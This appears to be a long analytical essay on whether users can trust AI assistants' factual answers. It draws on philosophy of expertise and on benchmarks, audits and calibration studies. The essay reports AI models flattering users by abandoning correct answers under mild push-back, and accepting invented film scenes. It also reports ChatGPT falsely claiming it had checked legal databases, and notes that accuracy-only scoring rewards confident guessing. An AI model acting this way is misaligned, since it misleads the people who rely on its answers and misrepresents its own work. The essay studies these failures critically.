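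So she needs the assistant's score on questions like hers, but the toothache question belongs to several classes. It can be grouped with questions about medicines, painkillers or maximum doses, with questions in English, or perhaps with questions asked at the end of a long conversation. The assistant's accuracy may differ between these classes. A narrow class fits her question better but contains fewer tested answers, which makes the accuracy estimate less certain. If testers find 1,900 right answers out of 2,000, the true rate is probably between 94% and 96%. If they narrow the class to 20 questions and find 19 right answers, the true rate could be anywhere from 75% to almost 100%.

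Magnus, in *On trusting chatbots*, argues that a single reliability figure for chatbots makes no sense because programs differ and a developer may alter one between two conversations. When a program stops giving a well-known wrong answer, outsiders can't tell whether it has improved in general or the company has fixed only that answer. Accuracy also depends on the topic and the wording of the question. Magnus concludes that we should not treat the matter as purely empirical. But these are equally good reasons to measure accuracy topic by topic, with varied wording, and to repeat the tests after each update.

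### When two assistants agree

One easy way to check an answer is to ask a second assistant, but how much this helps depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. Suppose each answers 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. If their errors are independent, both are right on 81 questions and both are wrong on one, so about 99% of the 82 answers they agree on are right. If they make exactly the same mistakes, they agree on all 100 answers and 90% are right, so their agreement doesn't make an answer more likely to be right. If they share half their errors, they agree on 90 answers, of which 85, or about 94%, are right.

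Two assistants' errors are probably not independent, because developers train their models on much of the same text and assistants that search the web may find the same page. Magnus thinks that asking several chatbots, or one chatbot several times, is little better than asking once. That seems too pessimistic, because disagreement can reveal errors. If one assistant gets ten questions wrong and a second repeats five of those errors, their answers still conflict on the other five.

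Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, worked out the general principle for human experts. Each expert who believes a claim multiplies the odds that it is true by some ratio. For a second expert who agrees with the first, the ratio is the probability that she would agree if the claim were true, divided by the probability that she would agree if it were false. In the independent case above, the first assistant's answer makes the odds 9 to 1, and the second's agreement multiplies them by nine again, to 81 to 1. A guru's blind followers would agree with him either way, so their ratio is one, and a thousand of them add no more support than the guru alone. The same is true of a follower who repeats only 80% of what the guru says, if she is as likely to repeat his errors as his truths. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector".

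In *When experts disagree*, David Coady denies that this principle always holds and thinks Goldman's proof makes an illegitimate assumption. A follower who chose her guru well may be an exception, since her loyalty is then some evidence that he is reliable. Similarly, if a developer selects training text with care, an assistant's agreement with a website may be weak evidence that the website is reliable. But this evidence is about the website as a whole and would not help much to identify its false claims.

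### Choosing between experts

Goldman's larger question was how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree when she cannot judge the matter herself. A general right to believe what people tell us does not help her, because she cannot believe both. Bell notes that people now face the same choice between AI systems. Goldman listed five kinds of evidence the novice might use: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals of their expertise (including qualifications), their interests and biases, and their past record.

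A novice can't easily compare experts by their arguments, because only specialists can assess many of the premises. But a novice may notice that one expert has an answer to every objection while the other has none, and Goldman thinks this is some evidence that the first knows more. He warns that quick, smooth replies may only show practice in debating. An AI assistant replies quickly and smoothly to almost any objection, so its replies are even weaker evidence that it knows more.

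Passing an exam is also weaker evidence of wider knowledge in a model than in a person. A pharmacist's degree is some evidence that she can answer questions that were not in her exams, because people who pass such exams usually know the rest of the subject too. A model with the same exam results may be much less accurate about rare drugs than about common ones.

As an example of bias, Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs. Of the studies with non-profit sponsors, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A user might likewise be wary if an assistant recommends its own developer's products. But an assistant can also make errors that benefit nobody, such as misstating the paracetamol limit, so the absence of a motive is little reassurance that an answer is right.

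Goldman thinks an expert's past record may be a novice's best evidence. To use it, she has to know which of the expert's earlier answers were right. He argues that she can sometimes know this, because a question only experts can answer today may be easy for anyone to answer later. Most people can't work out whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see. Similarly, someone who can't repair an air conditioner can tell whether it works afterwards. And since there are many more ways to fail than to succeed, an expert who keeps succeeding is probably not just lucky.

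Users can gather this kind of evidence about an assistant's advice on cooking or software, where mistakes soon show, but it is much harder to gather for maximum doses. It also takes many right answers, because an assistant that is wrong 14% of the time still has about a 5% chance of getting 20 in a row right. In the painkiller example, the woman had to be about 98% sure before she could act without checking. To rule out a lower accuracy by the same 5% standard, she would need about 134 right answers in a row, all on questions of that kind and from the same version of the assistant. She can't collect that many herself, though testers can.

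Goldman calls his conclusion mixed, since a juror, for example, cannot look up a witness's record. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues for giving up the problem altogether. The user of an assistant is often better off than Goldman's novice because she can look the matter up herself. If she has the leaflet that came with a medicine, she can read the dose there instead of deciding whether the assistant or her sister is the better judge of it.

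### Do the usual clues work with chatbots?

Magnus discusses five ways people judge what they read online and argues that all of them work badly, or only in part, with chatbots. The argument is most convincing about style. Someone who can write like a physicist has usually learned some physics, so the right style is a sign of knowledge in a person but not in a language model.

Readers can also ask whether the content is plausible. Magnus asked ChatGPT about the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, an idea in the philosophy of science, and it replied that the name came from William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. Readers can see that this is wrong without knowing what the thesis is. Magnus accepts using plausibility to reject claims but not to support them, because a chatbot does not distinguish assertions from guesses. But plausibility can also support a claim. If a yes-or-no claim was already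 90% likely, and a source that is right 95% of the time confirms it, the claim becomes more than 99% likely, whether the source was asserting or guessing. A better reason for caution is that a model's errors are often plausible too, so readers will catch fewer of them this way.

Another method is to test a source on topics the reader already knows and, if it does well, believe it on other topics. (Magnus calls this calibration, in a different sense from the match between confidence and accuracy.) An ordinary source is unlikely to become unreliable exactly where the reader's knowledge ends. ChatGPT, however, could give a good account of inductive risk, a much-discussed topic related to the thesis, and then a bad account of the thesis itself, which only a handful of papers mention by that name. This may happen because subjects that few people write about are the ones that a reader is unlikely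 to know and a model is likely to get wrong.

Magnus also argues that a chatbot can't be an authority because it has a model of what people say but no model of the world. One piece of evidence against this is that a small language model trained only on moves from the board game Othello developed an internal representation of the board. Magnus replies that a chatbot learns from every kind of text, so it could have such a representation only as one part of its model of discourse, and other parts may interfere with it. Perhaps they do, but we can't infer from this how often, and the user needs to know how often the answers are wrong.

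The main example of such failure is a 2023 court case in which a judge fined two American lawyers for citing decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When one of them asked whether the cases were real, ChatGPT replied that it had checked legal databases, which it had no way of doing. Magnus's own tests, also in 2023, used ChatGPT 3.5. Many assistants can now search the web, so when one says it has looked something up, that may well be true, and the user can often open the page to check.

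The last method is to compare several sources. Magnus asks why someone who is going to consult traditional sources anyway would consult the chatbot at all. One reason is that checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Someone who remembers the plot of a film but not its title could search for an hour, but if an assistant suggests a title, she can look it up in a few seconds and doesn't have to take the assistant's word for it.

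Magnus claims that anyone who trusts a chatbot should be able to explain why, but does not claim to have proved that nobody should trust one. A good test result on questions of the same kind would be one such explanation, and it isn't among the five methods.

### Should an authority's word replace one's own reasons?

Suppose the woman has good evidence that the assistant is more reliable about medicines than she is, but its answer conflicts with what she thought. Zagzebski (2014) argues in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* that the fact that an authority believes something should replace a person's other reasons on the matter, not just add to them. Philosophers call this pre-emption. Zagzebski thinks it is rational when a person conscientiously judges that she is more likely to reach the truth by believing the authority than by working things out herself. In her view, even a satellite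 navigation system can be this kind of authority, although authority between people also involves a relationship of trust.

The main argument for pre-emption comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. If I weigh my opinion against that of someone more reliable, I will sometimes overrule them, and in those cases I err at my own higher rate. I can match their record only by always following them. *Experts and Peer Disagreement* (Lackey 2018) describes experiments that Zagzebski uses to support this argument. A light flashes green 75% of the time and red the rest, and the task is to predict the next flash. People predict green about 75% of the time, so they are right on about 63% of flashes if the order is random. Rats always choose green and are right on 75%.

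Lackey points out that this argument supports following the authority, not discarding your other reasons. You could keep them and always let the authority's word outweigh them, with the same success. You could do even better by following the authority except when you know it is wrong. Zagzebski allows that in extreme cases you could stop regarding someone as an authority, such as a doctor who told you to take 4,000 pills an hour. But Lackey replies that this advice seems outrageous only because of what you already know about pills, so you must have weighed it against that knowledge.

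An authority may also lack information that the other person has. *Epistemic Authority* (Jäger, 2022) retells a story by the philosopher Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot had carefully calculated that he should fly part of a route at 9,500 feet. His instructor called this nonsense and told him to fly at 5,500 feet by another route, without giving a reason. Bocheński could not tell whether the instructor had considered the same things he had. The woman with the toothache, by contrast, knows that she didn't mention her cold remedy. If she let the assistant's figure of 4 grams replace all her other reasons, she would ignore the fact that makes that figure wrong for her.

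Constantin and Grundmann, who defend pre-emption, reply that when a layperson has a method at least as good as the authority's, the question is no longer in the authority's domain. For example, an astronomer may predict that a comet will be visible to the naked eye, but anyone can look up that night and see that it isn't. Jäger objects that the astronomer would then lose her authority on the question even if people looked up and saw the comet. Hexsel defends a narrower version of pre-emption that allows people to rationally disagree with an authority in a limited range of cases. Pre-emption becomes more like weighing the evidence as its defenders allow more exceptions.

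The two views can still lead to different decisions about checking. Suppose the assistant is right on 95% of yes-or-no questions about medicines, the woman's own opinions are right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. When they agree, the answer is about 98% likely to be right. When they disagree, the assistant's answer is 89% likely to be right, so if she has to pick one, she should pick the assistant's, as Zagzebski would advise. But if acting on a wrong answer would be 15 times as bad as having to check, she needs to be a little over 93% sure before she acts unchecked. So when they disagree, she would check if she weighed both opinions, but she would act unchecked if she replaced her own opinion with the assistant's, because she would then be 95% sure.

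Weighing reasons has its own difficulty because two reasons may share an origin. If her opinion came from the same website as the assistant's answer, adding the two together would count one piece of evidence twice. Lackey therefore argued in the earlier *To preempt or not to preempt* that we should not always add an authority's reasons to our own, or always replace ours with them.

Arnon Keren, who accepts pre-emption but not Raz's argument for it, points out that a person who disagrees with an authority can also suspend judgement. Zagzebski replies that the authority can recommend suspending judgement too, so it is still best to follow the authority. For an AI assistant, this reply works only if the assistant declines to answer when it has no good basis for one.

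Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, argues that pre-emption is riskier with AI systems than with human experts. Their successes can make them seem infallible, and they lack warning signs such as hesitation. Lange also worries that doctors and other professionals who always defer to a system will lose the skill to notice its mistakes. On Lange's alternative, people should by default defer to a system that has proved more reliable than they are, but should withhold or reconsider this deference in four situations:

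- The question lies outside the domain in which testers have validated the system.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
- The user has evidence that the system plausibly did not consider.

The last of these covers the cold remedy, and Lange notes that a user can also give the system the missing information and ask again. Lange thinks few current systems qualify for this default, and that those that come close are specialised, such as programs that read medical images. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) denies that any AI system can have genuine expertise, however accurate its predictions are. Even for a system that did qualify, Lange's four conditions leave out how serious an error would be. The answer about the painkiller and the blood-pressure tablets could meet all four and be 95% likely to be right, and still be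 worth checking by phone.

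## How often are assistants' factual statements wrong, and on what?

The 95% in these examples was an assumption. Measured accuracy varies widely, depending on which questions testers ask and what they count as an error. When UNESCO and University College London tested leading models on climate science in 2026, the best answered 88% to 96% of textbook-style questions correctly, according to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026). Developments Today's *Prompt framing still breaks AI reliability* reports that when NewsGuard, a US company that rates news sites, tested the French chatbot Le Chat on false news stories, its error rate in English was 50%. Neither result is much help in judging how accurate assistants are about drug doses.

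### Short questions with one right answer

The simplest test uses questions that each have one short answer, such as the year someone won a prize. OpenAI's SimpleQA, a 2024 set of 4,326 such questions, sorts replies into correct, incorrect and not attempted. A reply is correct only if it contains the reference answer and nothing that contradicts it. Replies that abstain, such as "I don't know", count as not attempted.

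Accuracy, the main figure usually reported, is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. It treats an abstention and a wrong answer as equally bad. SimpleQA results that OpenAI published in 2025 for two of its smaller models show how much information this can leave out.

| Out of 100 questions | o4-mini | GPT-5 thinking mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24 | 22 |
| Wrong | 75 | 26 |
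| Not attempted | 1 | 52 |
| Wrong answers among those attempted | 76% | 54% |

Although o4-mini is slightly more accurate than the other model, a user who acts on every answer does worse with it. If she gains 10 points for each right answer and loses 10 for each wrong one, over 100 questions she loses a net 510 points with o4-mini and 40 with the other model. A developer that trains for accuracy alone therefore rewards guessing.

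The error rate among attempted questions can also mislead. A model that answered only its easiest question could score perfectly and be almost useless, so a good test reports both figures. Some tests combine them by subtracting points for wrong answers. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses nine, a model should answer only when it is more than 90% likely to be right. The same threshold applies to a user who could lose nine times as much from a wrong answer as she could gain from a right one.

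Both models did badly partly because OpenAI kept only questions that at least one of its models at the time had answered wrong. Such a test is good for comparing models but greatly overstates how often they get everyday questions wrong. OpenAI also estimated that about 3% of its reference answers were wrong, so differences between models that score close to 97% mean little.

Web search greatly improves accuracy on questions like these. GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model in 2024, got 38% right without search, and in March 2025 OpenAI reported 90% for a version that searched the web. These scores are old, but the gap shows that many of the errors came from missing information. The test also suits search unusually well, because the question writers had to find the answers on web pages.

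Developers now also test their models on real conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) measures hallucination in cases that users had flagged. These cases are closer to everyday use than quiz questions, but their error rate would be higher than that of ordinary conversations, and they exclude errors that nobody noticed. Anthropic describes hallucination in Sonnet 5 as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6, which doesn't show how likely an answer is to be wrong.

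*跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 极客公园, reports that developers complained that GPT-6.2 hallucinated more, although its official test scores had risen. The article appeared within hours of the model's release, so the complaints are weak evidence about how often the model errs.

### Long answers

Most replies contain more than one fact, so testers split a reply into separate claims and check each one. In FActScore, a 2023 test, Min and colleagues asked models for short biographies and compared each statement with Wikipedia. Wikipedia supported 58% of the statements from ChatGPT at the time, and models did worse on people who had been written about less. Declining to write a biography didn't lower a model's score, because the testers left that person out.

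An unsupported statement in such a test may still be true, because Wikipedia might not mention the fact. The score also gives every claim the same weight. If the assistant had wrongly told the woman with the toothache to take up to 6 grams of paracetamol a day, but had been right about the gap between doses, the strength of a tablet and the warning about liver disease, three of its four claims would have been correct, even though the wrong one could have put her in hospital.

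Longer replies are also more likely to contain an error. If each claim is 95% likely to be right and the errors are independent, a reply with 20 claims has only a 36% chance of containing no error. A model can raise its score on accuracy tests by writing less or by adding safe but unnecessary statements, so some later tests also reward the number of correct facts in a reply.

### Audits of products in use

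Benchmarks usually test a model under fixed conditions. Auditors question assistants much as the public might, and often choose subjects where they expect problems.

Over five months in 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) asked versions of Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT about faked images, miscaptioned videos and false claims that were circulating online. It found 39 major errors. For example, two versions of Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT all described an AI-generated picture of Earth from the Artemis II mission as real. Full Fact does not say how many questions it asked, so the error rate is unknown. Its staff also used the interface that companies provide for other software, and the ordinary apps may behave differently.

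The audit is more useful for the kinds of mistake it found. Assistants often accepted fakes as real, but Gemini 3.1 Pro also dismissed genuine footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates as AI-generated. A user who doubted assistants only when they called a picture real would have believed that answer. Some errors continued after Full Fact had published its corrections. Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro still called the Artemis picture real, so publishing an accurate web page does not ensure that an assistant will use it.

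*Which AI chatbot spews the most false information?* (Desmarais, 2025) reports that ten popular chatbots gave false information in about one in three answers in NewsGuard's 2025 test. NewsGuard starts from false claims already in circulation and asks about each as a neutral question, as a question that assumes the claim is true, and as a request from someone who wants to spread it. The overall rate therefore combines answers to honest users with answers to people trying to spread false claims. Developments Today likewise reports that Le Chat's answers depended strongly on how the question was framed.

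These results also depend on how often the chatbots decline to answer. NewsGuard found that chatbots repeated a false claim in 18% of replies in August 2024 and in 35% a year later. Over the same period, the share of replies that declined to answer fell from 31% to zero, and the share that corrected the claim rose from 51% to 65%. Among the questions the chatbots did answer, the error rate rose from 26% to 35%. NewsGuard's explanation was that the chatbots had begun searching the web, where they found unreliable pages as well as good ones.

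The European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, ran a larger test with the BBC in 2025. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity about the news and graded some 3,000 answers. They found a significant problem in 45% of the answers, counting missing or misleading sources, poor context and opinion presented as fact as well as factual errors. *Get information from AI?*, an account of the findings, overstates the error rate in its headline, which calls AI "mistaken nearly half the time". About 31% of answers had serious sourcing problems and 20% had major accuracy problems. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, largely because of its sourcing. The 20% figure is the better measure of how often the news in an answer was wrong, though it describes products from mid-2025.

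Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, a more recent audit tested seven chatbots on questions about how to vote. Bot Mutiny's *Chatbots can change correct climate answers when challenged* (2026) says that 13.9% of the answers in this audit, which the broadcaster NPR reported, were outdated or inaccurate. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of NPR's report. If the figure is about right, these answers were wrong much less often than answers about viral fakes, but a voter given the wrong deadline could still miss the chance to vote.

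### Where errors are most common

These tests use such different questions that averaging their results would be meaningless. Comparisons within each test are more useful because they show which kinds of answers are worth checking.

**Obscure facts and exact numbers.** FActScore's results for little-known people fit Magnus's experience with an obscure philosophical thesis. Exact numbers about obscure subjects are probably especially likely to be wrong. A model that has seen little about a drug may still get its general type right from clues in the drug's name and the surrounding text. There are far fewer clues to whether the maximum dose is 40 or 60 milligrams, and both numbers fit the sentence equally well.

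**Recent events.** A model's parameters contain nothing about events after its training data ends. TrustList's *Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) gives June 2026 as that model's cutoff. Anthropic released the model on 9 November, so at release it already needed search to answer questions about the previous four months. Search may not be enough when an event is very new or resembles an older one. When Full Fact asked about a video of a London march in September 2025, several models misidentified it as a march by the same movement in May 2026. Grok also answered incorrectly that Zohran Mamdani was not mayor of New York, though he had taken office in January 2026.

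A question can contain a false premise, and an assistant may accept it. A researcher at the Rochester Institute of Technology, writing in Stuff, describes asking ChatGPT about "the scene with the Hitler reference" in the film *Good Will Hunting*. The film has no such scene, but ChatGPT described one in vivid detail. The researcher's group then tested five leading models on 1,000 popular films and 1,000 popular novels. Each model generated true and false statements about each work, then judged them in a separate conversation. Finally, the researchers presented the model with its own false statements as if they were true, with remarks such as "I really love the scene where …".

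Models sometimes accepted a statement that they had identified as false when asked neutrally, so ignorance can't explain those errors. Claude resisted best, followed by Grok and ChatGPT, with Gemini and DeepSeek further behind. A user can avoid some of this risk by asking whether a scene exists instead of what happens in it. Similarly, "What is the daily limit for paracetamol?" is a safer question than "Why is the daily limit 6 grams?"

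**Less-used languages.** The climate researchers put the same questions to five models in 13 languages. The models' average accuracy was 88.6% in English, 83.6% in Hindi and Bengali, 81.4% in Urdu and 78.3% in Swahili, where the error rate was nearly double that in English. Global Issues reports that results in Spanish, French and Portuguese were similar to those in English. In the earlier example of the pharmacy's opening hours, it was rational to act on an answer without checking it if it was more than 80% likely to be right. At these rates, someone asking in Swahili should ring the pharmacy before going, while someone asking in English would not need to.

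**Judgements about evidence.** The climate report also found that models were much better at recalling facts than at reasoning from them. Even the strongest models were right only 71% to 77% of the time when asked whether a piece of evidence supported or contradicted a claim. The models averaged 33.8%, about the same as guessing, when asked whether two climate policies together would achieve more than, less than or the same as the sum of their separate effects. Yet *AI models are easy to pressure into giving false climate information* (Heath, 2026) reports that climate scientists judged some of the models' open-ended explanations comparable to PhD-level work. A user impressed by such an explanation may wrongly expect the same quality when she asks what a new study proves.

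**Citations.** Invented references, like those in the 2023 court case, are easy to expose because a search for the title finds nothing. A real source that doesn't support the claim is harder to catch because the user has to open it and read the right passage. Some of the strongest models still cite sources poorly. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's own assessment that Claude Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, invokes "literature with only shallow contextual relevance". That assessment came from an exercise in which specialists used the model to plan research, so it doesn't show how often the sources cited in everyday answers fail to support the claims.

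### Agreeing with the user

The invented film scenes are partly a case of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. One likely cause is that developers train models on people's ratings of answers, and people tend to rate agreement highly. A friendly manner may strengthen this tendency. Sycophancy, unlike ignorance of obscure facts, can make an assistant wrong about things it would otherwise get right.

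For the climate report, researchers took questions that 15 models had answered correctly and challenged the answers, first with simple disagreement, then by claiming expertise, and then with fabricated evidence. *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back* (Das, 2026) reports that accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points. Every model abandoned some correct answers, and some could be pushed into agreeing that carbon dioxide is not the main driver of climate change.

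About eight in ten of the changes came at the first sign of disagreement. This is a share of the answers that models changed, not of all their answers. For example, if a model gets 90 of 100 questions right and pressure reduces that to 57, it has abandoned 33 right answers, about 26 of them at the first objection.

Changing an answer can be reasonable, since an assistant should give some weight to good evidence from a user and often can't tell whether a study she describes is real. A model that changed its answers only in response to fabricated evidence might be no worse than a person who believed a convincing lie. But a bare "I don't think that's right" was enough for most of the changes, and it contains almost no evidence about the climate.

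The challenge test started only from right answers, so it doesn't show how often the models would have corrected wrong ones, which matters to anyone who tests an assistant by objecting to its answer. Suppose 90 of 100 answers are right, and an objection makes the assistant withdraw 30 of the right ones and six of the ten wrong ones. A user who accepts every withdrawal will usually give up a true belief for a false one or for none, because 30 of the 36 withdrawn answers were right. This happens even though the assistant is nearly twice as likely to withdraw a wrong answer as a right one. An objection would be a better test if the assistant also had to cite a source for its new answer.

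Sycophancy also makes an assistant's agreement weaker evidence that the user is right. In the earlier example, an answer that the woman and the assistant reached independently was about 98% likely to be right. If she gives her opinion first, and the assistant adopts it in a third of the cases where it would otherwise have disagreed, the figure falls to about 86%. She can avoid this by asking before she says what she thinks.

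Users can sometimes affect an answer without openly disagreeing. In a 2025 investigation, *AI chatbots share climate disinformation and recommend climate denialists to susceptible personas*, the campaign group Global Witness had chatbots talk to invented users who seemed open to conspiracy theories. If assistants adjust their factual statements to such cues, people who hold a false belief are the least likely to have it corrected.

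All the figures from the 15-model test come from one report on one subject, and the many news stories about that report are not separate confirmations, as Bot Mutiny points out. The film and novel study, which is independent of the report, found the same kind of failure on a subject with no political stakes. It also found clear differences between models, which suggests that developers can reduce the problem.

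## Can an assistant judge how likely its own answer is to be right?

Objecting to an assistant's answer is a poor way to test it, since many models withdraw right answers as well as wrong ones. The user could instead ask how likely the answer is to be right. A good reply would give the probability for that specific question, whereas a published accuracy score gives only an average over similar questions.

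### Four kinds of estimate

As a model generates text, it assigns a probability to every word or part of a word that could come next. A tester with access to these numbers can look up how probable the model made "4 grams". This measures how strongly the model favoured that wording, not how likely the claim is to be true. For example, "4 g" and "4,000 milligrams" state the same dose but take some of the probability away from "4 grams". The probability can also mislead when a model works through a problem before answering. Once the working contains "so the limit is 4 grams", the same words are almost certain to follow in the answer, even if the working is wrong. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) ran into this bias in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* and based their main results on stated confidence instead. Testers can get closer to the claim by showing the model an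 answer, asking whether it is true, and reading off the probability of "true". But developers of commercial models often don't release these probabilities.

A tester without that access can ask the same question many times and count how often the answers agree. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because the birthday is in autumn. Agreement measures how stable an answer is, so it exposes facts that a model makes up afresh each time, but not a misconception that it repeats. Generating twenty answers also takes about twenty times as much computing as generating one.

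The user can also ask the model for the percentage chance that its answer is right. The model generates this number in the same way as the rest of its reply, so the number can be wrong too. It also tends to be round. On one of the tests Michael and colleagues ran, 91% of the percentages from ordinary chat models were multiples of five, compared with 61% of those from reasoning models, which generate long reasoning before they answer.

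Finally, the assistant can use words such as "probably" or "I think". These fit naturally into a reply but are the hardest to score, because somebody has to decide what number "probably" stands for.

### Scoring the estimates

Suppose an assistant answers ten questions. It states 90% confidence in five answers, four of which are right, and 60% confidence in the other five, two of which are right.

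Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the gap between confidence and accuracy. The tester sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence, then finds the difference in each bin between the average confidence and the share of right answers. The ECE is the average of these differences, weighted by each bin's share of the answers. For example, if two bins each hold half the answers and their differences are 0.1 and 0.2, the ECE is 0.15.

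The Brier score counts each right answer as 1 and each wrong one as 0, squares the difference between that number and the answer's stated confidence, and averages the squares. A right answer at 90% adds 0.01 to the total and a wrong one adds 0.81, while at 60% a right answer adds 0.16 and a wrong one adds 0.36. The score is therefore (4 × 0.01 + 0.81 + 2 × 0.16 + 3 × 0.36) / 10, or 0.225. Lower is better on both measures.

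Suppose the assistant had stated 60% for all ten answers. Six of the ten are right, so its ECE would be zero. But like Ruth, who believed every answer equally, a user couldn't tell which ones to check. Researchers measure discrimination with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

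| Stated confidence in the same ten answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for five, 60% for five | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.71 |
| 60% for all ten | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 80% for five, 40% for five | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |

Of the first two rows, the second has the better ECE, but only the first helps a user find errors. *CALIBER* (2026), a paper on training models to state their confidence, therefore reports AUROC alongside ECE and the Brier score. The last row keeps the grouping of the first and corrects the numbers. A tester with enough graded answers can easily make that correction, but no relabelling of the second row would help a user find errors.

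ECE also depends on how the tester chooses the bins. Suppose half the answers in the 60% to 70% bin have 62% confidence and 80% of them are right, while the other half have 68% confidence and 50% of them are right. Average confidence and average accuracy are both 65%, so the bin adds nothing to the ECE, even though both groups are off by 18 points and the less accurate group has the higher confidence.

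The Brier score avoids bins. It is also a proper scoring rule, which means that the expected score is best when the stated confidence equals the real chance of being right. If that chance is 60%, stating 60% gives an expected score of 0.24, while stating 90% gives a worse score of 0.33. But the Brier score also depends on accuracy. A model that is right 90% of the time and always states 90% scores 0.09, better than every row in the table, even though its confidence does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. So Brier scores are comparable only on the same questions, and even then it helps to know how many answers were right.

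### Why a guess can pay

Tests that score only accuracy reward guessing. A model that guesses a person's birthday at random has about one chance in 365 of being right, so on average it scores higher than one that answers "I don't know" and gets zero. Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep guessing because developers tune them to score well on tests of this kind. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance, and the tenth gave partial credit.

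They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question and giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining, and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. An answer with probability p of being right then earns p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t) on average. This simplifies to (p − t)/(1 − t), which is above zero only when p is greater than t. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 at a threshold of 50%, 3 at 75% (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3), and 9 at 90%.

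The argument shows what the marking rewards, but the rule can't by itself produce a model with a good estimate of p. There is also evidence that the training that turns a raw model into an assistant makes such estimates worse. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested six openly available models before and after that training, using MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, and measured confidence from the probabilities the models gave the four options. On average, the training raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points but raised ECE by 13.1 points, and putting the questions in conversation format added another 2.7. One possible cause is guess-friendly marking, and another, suggested by Michael and colleagues, is that people who rate answers may prefer the ones that sound sure. These results don't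 distinguish between the two.

### How good are the numbers?

In a preregistered study, Michael and colleagues gave 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Meta six sets of questions, from science trivia to law-school logic puzzles. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, but only 79% of their answers were right. Their confidence was too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones, a pattern psychologists also find in people.

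In a cleaner test of this, models were given only a person's sex and an age already reached, then asked to guess the person's age at death and state the probability that the guess would fall within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. For a guess within one year, the models stated 34% on average, while the real figure, based on US life tables, was 10%. For a guess within 20 years, they stated 81% and the real figure was 92%. The stated probabilities rose with the wider margin, but by less than the real ones. A stated 80% on a hard question is therefore best read as less than 80%, though a user may not know which questions are hard for a model.

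Reasoning models did much better on this task. Their average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.04, compared with 0.15 for chat models, and the correlation between stated and real probability was 0.94, compared with 0.48. Using lifespans may make them look better calibrated than they generally are, since the life tables are public and may well have been in their training text.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tried 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Some asked for exact calculations, others for a particular word in a well-known book, and 50 were practically unanswerable, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. Brier scores ran from 0.103 to 0.367. Picking one of the four options at random and stating 25% would score 0.1875, and five of the models did worse than that. On the unanswerable questions, the best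 models mostly stated about 25%, as they should if they were guessing, although they picked the right option more often than that.

The paper stresses that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was not the best calibrated. The evidence for this is very weak, because its Brier score and that of the best-scoring model, Claude Opus 4.6, both round to 0.103. A volunteer with internet access and one minute per question got 70.5% right and scored 0.105. Someone who stated 70.5% confidence in every answer would have scored 0.208, so the volunteer must have been good at telling sound answers from guesses. Gemini scored about the same as the volunteer but got 82.7% right, so more of its score came from accuracy. A single volunteer is a weak basis for comparing models with people.

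A newer model was poorly calibrated but could still discriminate between problems it was more and less likely to solve. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometry and analysis that it rated itself at least 50% likely to resolve, give a probability for each, and then attempt them. After the researchers removed 13 that were unclear, already solved or otherwise unsuitable, the average stated probability was 61.7%, but the model resolved only nine of the 87, or 10.3%. Its Brier score of 0.351 was worse than the 0.25 it would have received for stating 50% for every conjecture. Its AUROC was 0.71, the same as in the first row of the table above. It resolved four of the 17 conjectures to which it had given 75% or more, and five of the other 70. A mathematician with time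 for only a few problems would do well to choose those the model ranked highest, without relying on the probabilities it stated.

The gap is probably larger than the model's usual overconfidence, because a list of only the problems the model rated highly will include its overestimates and leave out its underestimates. Nine successes are also too few to estimate the AUROC precisely, and predicting success on a problem is a different task from rating a finished answer.

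### Whose answer is it?

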